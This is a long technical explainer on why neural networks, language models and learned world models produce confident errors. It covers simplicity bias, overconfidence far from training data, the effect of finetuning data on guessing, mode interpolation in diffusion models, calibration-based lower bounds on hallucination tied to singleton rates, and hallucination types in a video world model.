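Normalisation layers limit the size of a transformer's hidden vectors. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so (1, 2, 3) and (100, 200, 300) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22). Many transformers apply this layer, or a close variant, just before the unembedding matrix, which bounds the length of the final hidden state and, for any fixed set of weights, the size of the logits.

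The last ingredient is the optimiser. Many functions fit the training data, and gradient descent tends to find simple ones. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, made this precise for functions of yes/no inputs, coded as +1 and –1. Any such function is a sum of products of inputs, and its degree is the number of inputs in the largest product. The majority vote of three people, for example, has degree 3:

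(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ – x₁x₂x₃) / 2

Now suppose the first two people never both vote no in the training data. A function of degree 2 then agrees with the majority on all six recorded combinations:

(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ – x₁x₃ – x₂x₃) / 2

For two noes and a yes, the majority is –1, but the simpler function gives +1, the same value as for a recorded yes majority. The additive door model is likewise the simplest function that passes through the three recorded log-odds, in this case with degree 1.

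Abbe and colleagues proved that training converges to lowest-degree functions for random-feature models, in which only the last layer learns, and for two kinds of linear network. They did not prove this for transformers, but in their experiments encoder-only transformers, which read the whole input at once, showed the same tendency. The tendency could persist or fade under a language model's causal mask, which hides later tokens from earlier positions.

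Two other papers narrow the claim. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe, 2024) found that transformers may not learn the lowest-degree function when the inputs are plain integers. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) gives a counterexample with strings of bits that contain at most one zero. No training string had a zero in the last five bits, yet the transformer reached 100% accuracy on strings that did, contrary to the lowest-degree prediction. The paper argues that a better measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest program that computes the function, in a language designed to mirror transformer operations. Transformers therefore seem to favour simple functions, but nobody has a general rule for which functions are simple for a transformer.

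### Confidence far from the data

The door example combines familiar parts in a new way. An input can also be unfamiliar in itself, like a door made of light. Two well-known findings seem to conflict on how a network's confidence changes as inputs move away from the training data.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that confidence can rise towards 100% in classifiers with ReLU activations, which keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions, and within each region the logits are linear functions of the input. Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it outward along a straight line. The line can't leave a convex region and come back, so after finitely many crossings it stays in one region.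 There, one class usually has a logit that grows faster than the others, and the gap between them grows in proportion to α. As the gap grows, softmax pushes that class's probability towards 100%. Doubling a gap of 4.4, which corresponds to the 98.8% for the iron door, raises the probability to 99.98%.

The proof also requires that no two classes have exactly the same slope in a region, a condition Hein and colleagues consider very weak. In an experiment, they scaled up images of random noise until the network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

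This proof does not apply to networks with layer normalisation. Dividing by a standard deviation is nonlinear, so the logits are no longer linear within regions. Normalisation also removes the input's scale, so scaling the input has little effect. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that, for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on squared error, a single normalisation layer anywhere in the network keeps the expected output bounded, however far the input is from the data. In small experiments, networks without normalisation continued the local trend at the edge of the data indefinitely, while networks with it levelled off.

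Ziomek and colleagues also tested prediction of a structural property of proteins larger than any in training. Networks with normalisation explained about 50% of the variance and those without it explained 31%, although all had explained between 58% and 60% on proteins of familiar size. They caution that a bounded prediction can still be wrong. They also show that the guarantee depends on the training process, because some parameter settings that minimise the training loss give arbitrarily large outputs even with layer normalisation.

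Bounding a classifier's logits also does little to prevent overconfidence. A normalised hidden state with 4,096 entries has a length of 64, before any learned rescaling. If the output vectors for "opens" and "stays shut" differ by a vector of length 1, the gap between their logits can still reach 64, which makes the model practically certain. Layer normalisation therefore removes the cause of overconfidence identified by the theorem, but does not make the model cautious. A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum context length also has only finitely many possible inputs, so its inputs cannot be scaled up indefinitely anyway. The original theorem matters more for models whose inputs are unbounded continuous measurements, such as forces or speeds.

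Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) observed the opposite in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions moved towards the best constant prediction, the one that would minimise the training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, this is the share of each label in the training data. For the door log, it is the overall average of 77%.

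Kang and colleagues ran experiments on eight datasets with three loss functions, using convolutional networks for images and a small transformer for text. They measured how unfamiliar new inputs were by how easily another classifier could tell them from the training inputs. They trace the effect to the network's internal vectors, which line up less well with the weight matrices when the input is unfamiliar. The vectors shrink from layer to layer, and the output depends more on the bias terms, which are the same for every input. Networks with layer normalisation showed similar trends.

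However, adversarial images moved predictions away from the constant. So did a type of speckled noise in a model that estimates age from faces, possibly because the network treated rough texture as wrinkles.

The two findings are compatible, because Hein and colleagues make an input larger without limit, while Kang and colleagues mostly test rotated, blurred or restyled inputs of ordinary size. Ziomek and colleagues add that in very high dimensions, the condition that guarantees runaway outputs is unlikely to hold, because most pairs of training inputs are nearly at right angles to each other. Hein and colleagues' measurements on images also show some reversion. Their digit classifier had an average top confidence of 99.1% on digits and 46.3% on noise, and their CIFAR-10 classifier had 94.9% on its test photographs and 82.5% on noise. Confidence on noise was lower in both cases, but still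 well above the 10% that a network with no information should give each of ten classes.

This suggests two regimes, although neither paper tests the division directly. When every part of an input is familiar, as with the key and the iron door, the network has strong internal signals to combine, and its prediction can be sharper than anything in the data. When the parts are unfamiliar, the signals weaken and the prediction drifts towards an average. Adversarial inputs are an exception because they are strange but still produce strong signals.

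### From a hedged prediction to a definite answer

A text generator shows users only one draw from its distribution, so they cannot see when the distribution has reverted to an average. Suppose a language model has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, which accurately expresses its ignorance. When the program draws from this distribution, it prints a specific date, such as 14 March, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The date looks the same as one to which the model gave a probability of 99%. Always choosing the most likely date does not solve the problem, because the program still prints a single date without its probability.

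Once the program adds the date to the context, later tokens depend on it as they do on any other text. The model may then mention a spring birthday, which makes the passage more coherent but no more accurate. Sampling the answer repeatedly would show how much the dates vary, as it did with DeepSeek-V3, but a user who asks once sees only one date.

For a language model, the best constant prediction over all training text would be little more than a list of word frequencies. Models don't normally answer unfamiliar questions with a stream of "the" and "of", because most of the context is still familiar, including the grammar, the type of question and the form of an answer. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Kang, Wallace and colleagues proposed a more specific default prediction. Engineers usually finetune a pretrained model on example questions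 and answers, some of which require knowledge the model lacks. The model cannot easily learn those answers one by one, but it can lower its loss by learning what answers to such questions look like. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess" and predict that the model will use it for unfamiliar questions later.

To test the idea, Kang and colleagues finetuned the open model Llama 2 7B (2023) on the multiple-choice exam MMLU and on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. They first asked the pretrained model each question to rate how familiar it was. A TriviaQA question counted as unfamiliar if more than 6 of 12 sampled answers were wrong. They then changed only the training answers to the unfamiliar questions.

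In one MMLU experiment, the finetuning answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. Both finetuned models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even split over all four letters, and the second model's approached an even split between B and C.

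On TriviaQA, a model finetuned on correct answers to every question gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A model finetuned to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions gave that answer more often instead. A third model was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, but with the answers assigned to randomly chosen questions, and its behaviour did not vary with familiarity. Examples of refusal are therefore not enough unless they coincide with gaps in the model's own knowledge.

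The same pattern appeared in reward models, which score answers to train other models by reinforcement learning. A reward model gave high scores to unfamiliar test answers, true or false, if all the unfamiliar examples in its training data were correct answers, and low scores if they were all incorrect. Kang and colleagues used this to build a "conservative" reward model, training it on answers sampled from the same pretrained model, which tend to be wrong where that model lacks knowledge. They trained the standard version on answers written by GPT-3.5, whose knowledge has different gaps. The table gives the average share of true facts in texts written by the generators trained with each reward model.

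| Training method | Biographies | Book and film plots |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on reference texts | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

When prompted about *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show, the model finetuned on reference texts described a small, yellow, furry dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with conservative rewards described a series of short films featuring puppets, which is vaguer but much closer to the truth.

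These experiments finetuned one fairly small model for one narrow task at a time. Kang and colleagues say that their account works best for entirely unfamiliar questions, but many real questions are partly familiar. Even so, the results show that ordinary finetuning on correct answers makes the model guess in the right format by default, and that this default can be changed.

### Gaps in continuous outputs

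A model that predicts positions or images has no list of outcomes to choose from, but engineers usually train it on a loss that is closely related to likelihood. The simplest case is squared error. If a model predicts a mean μ and treats the outcome y as Gaussian (bell-shaped) around it with a fixed standard deviation σ, the negative log-likelihood is

(y – μ)² / (2σ²) + constant

Minimising squared error is therefore the same as maximising this likelihood. The best μ is the average outcome for the given input. If a swing door ends up fully open at –90° half the time and at +90° the other half, the average is 0°, so the model predicts a closed door, a position in which the door never ends up. With a fixed σ, the model cannot represent that two outcomes are possible.

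Diffusion models avoid most of this averaging by generating an output in many small steps. In training, the program adds Gaussian noise of varying strength to a data point, and the network learns to recover the original by minimizing squared error. To generate an output, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, drawing each step from a Gaussian whose mean comes from the network. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two Gaussians with the same variance is the squared distance between their means, divided by 2σ². Summed over all the steps, these terms give an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, apart from a constant.

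A diffusion model trained on suitably weighted squared errors maximises a lower bound on the likelihood. Engineers often choose other weights to get better-looking images. The loss then no longer equals this bound, but the best prediction at each noise level is still the average clean data point given the noisy one.

Flow matching trains a network to predict the velocity that carries noise to data. In the common version, a point z at time t is a mixture (1 – t)ε + tx of noise ε and data x, and the velocity is x – ε. Because z is known, predicting the velocity amounts to predicting x, and the squared errors are related by

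(velocity error)² = (data error)² / (1 – t)²

This is the denoising loss with a different weight at each t. Like cross-entropy, these losses have no term for actions that never occur in the data.

Smoothing affects the denoising step most where the data have gaps. We can put the two positions of the swing door at –1 and +1 and add noise with standard deviation σ. The best estimate of the original position from a noisy value z is then

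m(z) = tanh(z / σ²)

When σ is 0.1, this estimate rises from nearly –1 to nearly +1 as z moves from –0.02 to +0.02. The network has to reproduce this almost vertical step in a region with very few training examples. If it learns a gentler slope of 10, then at z = 0.05 it outputs 0.5, a door position that never occurs, when the correct estimate is almost exactly 1. The score, which is the direction in which the noisy data become more likely, equals (m(z) – z)/σ², so it becomes smoother too, which researchers call score smoothing. A sample that passes near the middle at low noise then no longer gets the strong push that would carry it to one side.

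*Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) defines a hallucination as a generated point where the true density is zero or vanishingly small. Mode interpolation occurs when this point lies on a line between two real ones. The simplest test used a diffusion model trained on one-dimensional data from several separate bell curves, with 100 million samples per histogram to make even rare outputs visible. Some samples fell in the gaps between neighbouring curves, where the data had essentially none. The paper reports that this happens frequently between nearby clusters. Applying the definition requires the true density, which is available for bell curves but not for photographs.

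Removing the smoothing entirely would make the model useless, because it could then only copy its training data. The exact best estimate for a finite training set is a weighted average of the training examples, and as the noise shrinks, nearly all the weight goes to the closest one. A diffusion model produces new images because its network doesn't reproduce the sharp steps between one example and the next. But the gap in the data looks the same whether the midpoint is a photograph someone could have taken, as it often is between two photographs of a door in different light, or an error, as it is between the two positions of the swing door.

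## Why a calibrated model must sometimes be wrong

A network that fills the gaps in its data will fill some of them wrongly. Better architectures and longer training can make such errors rarer, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove a lower limit on the error rate of any network that is calibrated in a weak sense, even if its training data contain no false statements. Likelihood training encourages this kind of calibration. Kalai and colleagues had already published the theorem in their 2025 preprint.

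The theorem needs this condition because some models never err, such as one that always refuses or one that copies out random documents from error-free training data.

### Generating outputs and judging them

Suppose a language consists only of statements about the birthdays of 100 people. With 365 possible dates for each person, there are 36,500 plausible statements, of which 100 are true. Writers produce only the true ones, each equally often. The training data cover 80 of the people. A sensible model gives 1% to each of the 80 statements in the training data and spreads the other 20% evenly over the 7,300 statements about the remaining people. Only one in 365 of those is true, so the model generates a false statement 19.9% of the time.

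In the general setting, the plausible outputs form a finite set, divided into valid outputs V and errors E. The training text follows a distribution p that gives no probability to errors. The model's distribution is p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to E.

Kalai and colleagues compare this error rate with performance on a yes/no task they call Is-It-Valid. Each test item is, with equal probability, either a valid output drawn from p or an error drawn uniformly from E. They turn a generative model into a classifier by labeling an output valid if p̂ assigns it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The share of wrong labels is err_iiv. The task is only a step in the proof, so nobody has to run it on a real model.

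In the birthday language, the cutoff is 1/36,400. Each statement about an unfamiliar person has a probability of 1/36,500, just below it, so the classifier labels all of them as errors, including 20 that are true. Those 20 make up 20% of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 10%.

The theorem states that

err ≥ 2·err_iiv – |V|/|E| – δ

where δ = |p̂(T) – p(T)| and T is the set of outputs above the cutoff. In the example, T contains the 80 familiar statements, which have a total probability of 80% under both distributions, so δ is zero. The ratio |V|/|E| is 100/36,400, or 0.3%. The bound is then 19.7%, very close to the actual 19.9%.

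To prove the theorem, we consider errors above the cutoff separately from valid outputs below it. An error above the cutoff has a probability of more than 1/|E| under the model but only 1/(2|E|) in the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

Now let B be the set of outputs below the cutoff. The classifier mislabels the valid outputs in B, which have probability p(B)/2 in the test, and twice that is p(B). By the definition of δ, the model assigns B a total probability of at least p(B) – δ. Valid outputs account for at most |V|/|E| of this total, because there are at most |V| of them and each has probability at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least p(B) – δ – |V|/|E|, must fall on errors. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

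### Why likelihood training keeps δ small

A model can avoid most of these errors by shifting probability towards statements it has seen. If the birthday model put 99% on the 80 familiar statements, it would generate a false one only about 1% of the time. The theorem still holds, because δ rises to 19% and the bound falls to 0.7%. But the expected loss on new text rises by 0.43 nats per statement, because one statement in five is about a person whose birthday statements now get almost no probability.

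Kalai and colleagues show that likelihood training generally opposes such a shift. Take any model, multiply the probabilities of all outputs above the cutoff by a factor s, and rescale everything to add up to 100%. The expected loss changes by

–p(T) ln s + ln(1 + (s – 1)·p̂(T))

The derivative at s = 1 is p̂(T) − p(T), and its absolute value is δ, so some small rescaling lowers the loss whenever δ is not zero. For the overconfident birthday model, the derivative is +0.19, so gradient descent would reduce s and move probability back to the unfamiliar people. This argument assumes that the network can approximate such a rescaling, which seems a mild requirement for a large model.

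A small δ is also a weak condition, because it concerns a single cutoff and even a model that spreads its probability evenly over all plausible outputs satisfies it. Anyone who can compute the model's probabilities can estimate δ by comparing how often real text and generated text have probabilities above the cutoff.

However, the derivative is of the expected loss on new text, not the loss on the training log. A model trained on the 80 familiar statements until its training loss could fall no further would put all its probability on them. It would never err, but its δ would be 20%, and its loss would be infinite the first time someone mentioned one of the other 20 people. Language models mostly avoid this overfitting because they often see each document only once and because engineers compare them on held-out text. The theorem is therefore about models that predict new text well.

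Evidence suggests that pretrained models are calibrated in related ways. In 2023, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Neither this result nor the next-token calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues reported measures δ for whole statements. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) explain why the difference matters, using the example of old models that predicted each word from the previous two. These models were naturally calibrated on single words but mostly produced gibberish.

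### Facts that appear once

The general bound is useful only if we know how hard the yes/no task is. Kalai and colleagues can calculate that difficulty for facts with no pattern behind them. They assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a list of possible answers and independently of every other question. Each training example contains either the correct answer or a refusal to answer, with fixed probabilities that can differ between questions. A refusal always counts as valid.

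If the answer to a question never appears in the training data, the data contain no information about it. The central step in the proof is therefore to treat the answer as if it were chosen after training ended. Suppose the classifier labels a share φ of the possible answers as valid. It rejects the true answer with probability 1 – φ and accepts a random false one with probability φ. On an even mixture of the two, it is wrong half the time for any φ. Twice its error rate on these questions is 100%, so the bound on the model's error rate is close to the share of text that answers questions whose answers are missing from the training data.

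Nobody can observe that share directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate it, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is the fraction of records in the sample that occur exactly once. It works because a record removed at random from the sample is new relative to the rest exactly when it has no duplicate. In the birthday language, 160 random statements would cover about 80 of the 100 people on average, and about 32 people would appear once. The estimate is 32/160, or 20%, which matches the share of new statements that would be about the 20 missing people.

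Kalai and Vempala were the first to connect this estimate to hallucination. Their bound was roughly the fraction of facts that appear once, which they call monofacts, minus the model's miscalibration. It covered text generated without a prompt and did not allow for refusals. The newer theorem includes both. It defines the singleton rate, sr, as the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples N. With a probability of at least 99%, every learning algorithm satisfies

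err ≥ sr – 2/min|E_c| – (35 + 6 ln N)/√N – δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The preprint and the journal version give the same constants. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, shows where they come from. For a failure probability γ, the sampling term is 6 ln(3N/γ)/√N. Setting γ to 1% turns the numerator into 6 ln 300 + 6 ln N, and 6 ln 300 is 34.2, rounded up to 35.

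The supplement also describes a calibrated algorithm that comes close to the bound. It memorises every answer it has seen. For other questions, it refuses as often as the writers do and otherwise picks an answer at random. The table shows both results for birthdays, with a singleton rate of 20% and 364 wrong dates for each person.

| Training examples | Lower bound for any model, before subtracting δ | Upper bound for the memorising algorithm |
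|---|---|---|
| 100 thousand | none | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

Kalai and colleagues summarise the theorem by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. The formula gives a minimum slightly below 20% for very large datasets and a much lower one for small datasets, because it subtracts a sampling term that grows as the dataset shrinks. With 100,000 examples that term is 33%, so the minimum is below zero and gives no information.

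### What the bound allows

The proof uses only the probabilities that a model gives to complete outputs, so the bound applies to any density estimator, whether it is a transformer or a table of counts. It also does not depend on generating text one token at a time. Any distribution over documents can be written as a series of next-token predictions, so token-by-token generation is statistically equivalent to generating whole documents at once. Some accounts blame token-by-token generation for errors because a model can begin a sentence that it has no true way of finishing. Kalai and Vempala accept that computational limits could make the procedure harmful in a real transformer.

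Refusals in the training data do not remove the bound. If writers decline half of all questions at random, a calibrated model also declines half, but it guesses on the rest, including those whose answers it has never seen. Refusals lower the singleton rate much more if they replace answers that would otherwise appear only once in the data. This fits the finetuning experiments by Kang, Wallace and colleagues, in which refusals helped only when they matched gaps in the model's own knowledge.

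The theorem does not show that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it used only a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would have a large δ, because it would refuse questions that writers of ordinary text would have answered. A model can give up calibration in this sense, by refusing exactly when it does not know the answer, and still report accurately how sure it is of its other answers. Later training can move a model in this direction, although Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks that give no credit for refusals discourage it.

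Many errors have other causes. Book and article titles usually appear in several places, such as publishers' pages and reference lists, so their singleton rate should be low, and so should the lower bound on errors. Yet language models became notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be the reason, because the same parameters must store many other kinds of information.

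A model may also be unable to represent the right rule. The simplest example is a model that predicts each word from the previous two and has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of…" and the same sentence with "He". The last two words are identical, so the model cannot tell when to write "her mind" and when to write "his mind". If both sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much data it has. For questions with exactly one correct answer among C choices, the general version is

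err ≥ 2(1 – 1/C)·opt

where opt is the lowest error rate on the yes/no task that any setting of the model's parameters can achieve. Neither δ nor the singleton rate appears in this formula. A better model can remove errors of this type. DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, whereas DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts letters reliably.

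### How much depends on the assumptions

Real facts are partly predictable. Someone called Noel is more likely than others to have been born in December, and people who eat the same lunch every day are predictable. Kalai and Vempala allowed for some of this by letting an unseen fact be up to r times as likely as the average unseen fact, which weakens the bound. They accept that a model could learn the habits of predictable eaters and hallucinate less about them. But a weak pattern makes little difference. If a name narrowed a birthday down to the 31 days of December, a random guess would still be wrong 97% of the time, compared with 99.7% without the hint.

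The assumption about questions is more doubtful. The theorem assumes that questions come from the same distribution in training and in use, and that the training data consists of ideal dialogues. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic but reply that errors may be even more common when it fails. That is plausible if users ask about obscure people or phrase their questions strangely. But if users ask mostly about celebrities whose birthdays appear thousands of times in the training data, the error rate in use could be well below the bound.

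The bound also depends on the number of possible answers, because with prompts the term |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of errors for any prompt. A single true/false question, which has only one possible error, makes the bound trivial for the whole collection. Applying the theorem separately to each group of similar questions, such as those about birthdays, avoids this. The theorem is harder to apply to open-ended requests with many good answers.

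### A test on films and biographies

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how these quantities relate. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 film facts at a time. Each fact listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They varied the share of monofacts from 0% to 100% by changing how often facts were repeated. As that share increased, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from 0% to about 50%.

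A slope of one half is consistent with the theorem, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the share of monofacts. But Miao and Kearns did not check the inequality strictly. The exact relationship varied a good deal across their models and datasets, so they treated the theorem as a guide to which quantities to change.

Making a model overconfident on purpose can reduce hallucination. In one set of bigram models, adding an extra count for 312 of 5,000 training facts cut hallucination by half in some cases. This is like raising the birthday model's probability on familiar statements from 80% to 99%. The model then draws less often from the uncertain tail, where true and false statements look alike.

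Miao and Kearns tested transformers by finetuning two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, both released by 2020, on 10,000 invented biographies. In the smaller T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times during the last third of training reduced hallucination by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly level, while it kept improving in a run without the repetition. In GPT-2, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by only 8–10%. Repeating examples at both stages helped none of the models.

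The GPT-2 results are modest, but they are more relevant to most current language models, which also predict text from left to right. The evidence for the link between monofacts and hallucination is stronger than the evidence for the remedy. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal that published it in 2026, and both the film facts and the biographies were designed to fit their theory. Miao and Kearns warn that repetition may make models mention the repeated facts too often and could harm their learning of general rules, such as those of arithmetic.

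### Validity and breadth

Another group of theorems shows a similar tension without assuming calibration. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, define a language as an infinite set of valid strings. An adversary picks one language from a list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. After each string, the learner must produce a new one, and it never receives feedback. It succeeds if, from some point on, everything it produces belongs to the chosen language.

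Since the 1960s, theorists have known that a learner in this position often cannot identify the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that it can still generate valid strings, for every countable list of candidates. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) summarizes their algorithm. At each step, it builds a chain of candidates that fit all the strings so far, with each language contained in the one before, and generates from a language far down the chain. Eventually the chain includes the true language, and every language after that is a subset of it, so the output is valid.

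To avoid errors, the learner gives up breadth. Suppose one candidate language contains all strings and the other only those of even length, and the adversary has so far shown only even-length strings. A learner that generates only even-length strings is right in both cases, but it may be ignoring half of the language. If it also generates odd-length strings, it may be producing errors. With two candidates, the learner can safely wait, because an odd-length string must appear eventually if such strings are valid. With infinitely many candidates, the learner may never resolve the doubt and may have to generate from ever smaller parts of the language.

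Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether a better algorithm could avoid this. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) studied a version of the problem in which the learner receives random samples from the language. They proved that, for most collections of languages, no generator in a large class that includes next-token predictors can, as the data grow, come to cover every unseen valid string while excluding every invalid one. Both goals become achievable for any countable collection if the training data also include invalid strings labelled as such. Labelled falsehoods made the same difference to the hallucination detector that Karbasi and colleagues studied.

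This result is broader than the singleton bound because it needs no assumption about random facts, but it is weaker because, unlike that bound, it doesn't estimate how often errors occur. It counts a generator as failing if it gives any probability to an invalid string. A softmax model gives some probability to every string, so it fails this standard however rarely it errs.

### From birthdays to state-action pairs

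We can apply the singleton bound to a world model by treating a state-action pair as the question and the next state as the answer. This works well when outcomes are arbitrary. For example, a building might have a very large number of cabinets, each containing one of 365 objects placed there at random. In a log of 100 million openings, 20% of the records are for cabinets opened only once. A world model trained on this log must predict the wrong object in at least 18% of new openings, minus δ, as with birthdays. A more practical example is the text behind a link that nobody has clicked, to the extent that the rest of the site gives no clue to it.

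The argument fits less well when the data follow fixed laws. If a log describes the position and speed of a thrown ball precisely enough, nearly every recorded pair occurs exactly once, so the singleton rate is close to 100%. Someone who applied the formula without checking its assumptions would conclude that a world model must almost always be wrong. But the same laws govern every throw, so the recorded throws contain information about the unrecorded ones. The proof's central step, which treats the outcome as if it were chosen after training, therefore fails. Kalai and Vempala make the same point about arithmetic, where they see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate.

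The general bound still applies to such a world model if we round the states to a finite set and the test uses the same mixture of pairs as the log. The error rate then depends on how well the model separates possible from impossible next states, which can improve with more data or a better architecture.

The door model has a more basic problem, because it predicts only "opens" or "stays shut". With one wrong answer per question, the formula subtracts 2/1, or 200%, so it gives no limit. The theorem on arbitrary facts allows only one valid outcome, but pushing the wooden door has two, since it opens half the time. The bound for multiple-choice questions is more useful when outcomes are certain. If a key always opened one door and never the other, a model that could not tell the doors apart would be wrong at least half the time, like the model that could not tell "she" from "he".

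None of these bounds covers the key and the iron door, because Kalai and colleagues weight each question by its frequency in the data, and this pair never appears there. Kalai and Vempala give a similar example for language, a prompt asking for the names of "the 15 Elves of San Salami". It may have no true completion, and their theorem does not cover such prompts.

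## Low-coverage regions in learned world models

A world model that learns from video has far more gaps in its training data than the single empty cell in the door log, because its states are images, its actions are lists of motor commands, and no dataset covers more than a small part of the combinations. Hansen and Wang claim that such gaps cause most hallucination and that better-chosen data can prevent it. To test this, they built MMBench2, which contains 427 hours of video from 210 simulated control tasks, including robot arms, walking robots, mazes and Atari games. It records the action at every frame, and each task comes with a working simulator, so anyone can check what would really have happened. They held out ten tasks and trained a model on about 20 million frames, or 370 hours, from the other 200.

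### From one frame to the next

The model has about 350 million parameters and follows the design of Dreamer 4, a world model from 2025. Its first part is a tokenizer, a network that compresses images. The tokenizer's encoder, a transformer, reduces each frame of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours from about 150,000 numbers to 4,096 numbers between –1 and 1, called a latent. The decoder turns a latent back into pixels. Hansen and Wang trained the encoder and decoder together by hiding up to 90% of each frame and penalising errors in the hidden parts, then froze both.

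The dynamics model is a transformer with 250 million parameters that predicts the next latent. For each time step, it reads one action token, 32 latent tokens and a few auxiliary tokens. Its history covers 24 frames, or 1.6 seconds. It makes each prediction by refining random noise in eight small steps. Hansen and Wang trained it by flow matching, with an extra term that teaches the network to take longer steps. Flow matching is related to likelihood but not equal to it, so their results bear only indirectly on exact maximum likelihood.

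The decoder then converts the predicted latent into a frame. For a rollout, the program adds the latent to the history, takes the next action and runs the dynamics model again. The encoder produces 4,096 numbers for any image, the dynamics model turns noise into a latent for any action, and the decoder produces a frame from any latent, so none of these stages can return "unknown".

### Three kinds of failure

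Hansen and Wang distinguish failures by the stage at which they arise. In a *perceptual* hallucination, the tokenizer misrepresents the current frame before the model predicts anything. For example, the tokenizer may encode a maze with an unfamiliar layout by putting the agent and the goal in the right places but drawing the walls of a maze from the training data. The dynamics model then makes its predictions for the wrong maze.

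One can measure this by encoding a frame, decoding it and comparing the result with the original. The usual score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which for pixel values between 0 and 1 is

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / mean squared error)

in decibels (dB), so 10 dB more means a tenth of the squared error. The tokenizer scored 38.3 dB on ten familiar tasks and 17.3 dB on the ten held-out ones, which corresponds to a squared error roughly 120 times as large.

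In an *action-marginalized* hallucination, the prediction hardly depends on the action. *AnyGoal* describes how this can arise in Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. Experts who are far from the block nearly always move towards it, so a model can predict their next position without using the action. Given a move away from the block, such a model may still show the agent approaching it. In effect, it predicts the average outcome under the policy π that collected the data:

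Σ_a π(a|s) · p(s′|s, a)

where s is the state, a the action and s′ the next state. The door log allows the same shortcut. People only pushed the iron door, so a model that ignores the action there and always returns 90% fits the log perfectly. It also returns 90% for the key, where the additive model returned 98.8%.

To test whether a world model ignores actions, Hansen and Wang shuffle the actions among the sequences in a batch and divide the resulting prediction error by the error with the correct actions. A ratio of 1 means the actions make no difference to the error, and Hansen and Wang count the actions as ignored if the ratio is below about 1.1.

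A *scene-diverging* hallucination is an impossible event during a rollout. In Pong, for example, the ball may jump back into play when someone scores. Hansen and Wang use rollout gain to measure divergence. This is the PSNR of the predicted frames minus the PSNR from repeating the last real frame. They count a rollout as divergent if its gain is zero or less.

### How errors grow in a rollout

Even without such an event, small errors add up. Suppose each prediction is off by at most ε, and the true dynamics multiply the distance between two nearby states by at most L per step. The error e_k after k steps then satisfies

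e_{k+1} ≤ L · e_k + ε

and if the rollout starts from the correct state and L is not 1,

e_k ≤ ε · (L^k – 1) / (L – 1)

After ten steps, the error is at most about 26ε if L is 1.2. If L is 0.8, the error never exceeds 5ε, because the dynamics shrink earlier errors at each step.

This calculation assumes that ε also holds at the states the model has predicted. If the rollout drifts into a region with few data, the error per step may increase, just as a language model can reach an unfamiliar context through its own output. Contact between objects can also increase the error, because a gripper that closes slightly too early may push an object away instead of lifting it. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei et al., 2026) reports that small errors during contact quickly lead to very different predicted outcomes, which are often closer to the successful runs in the training data than to what the robot would do.

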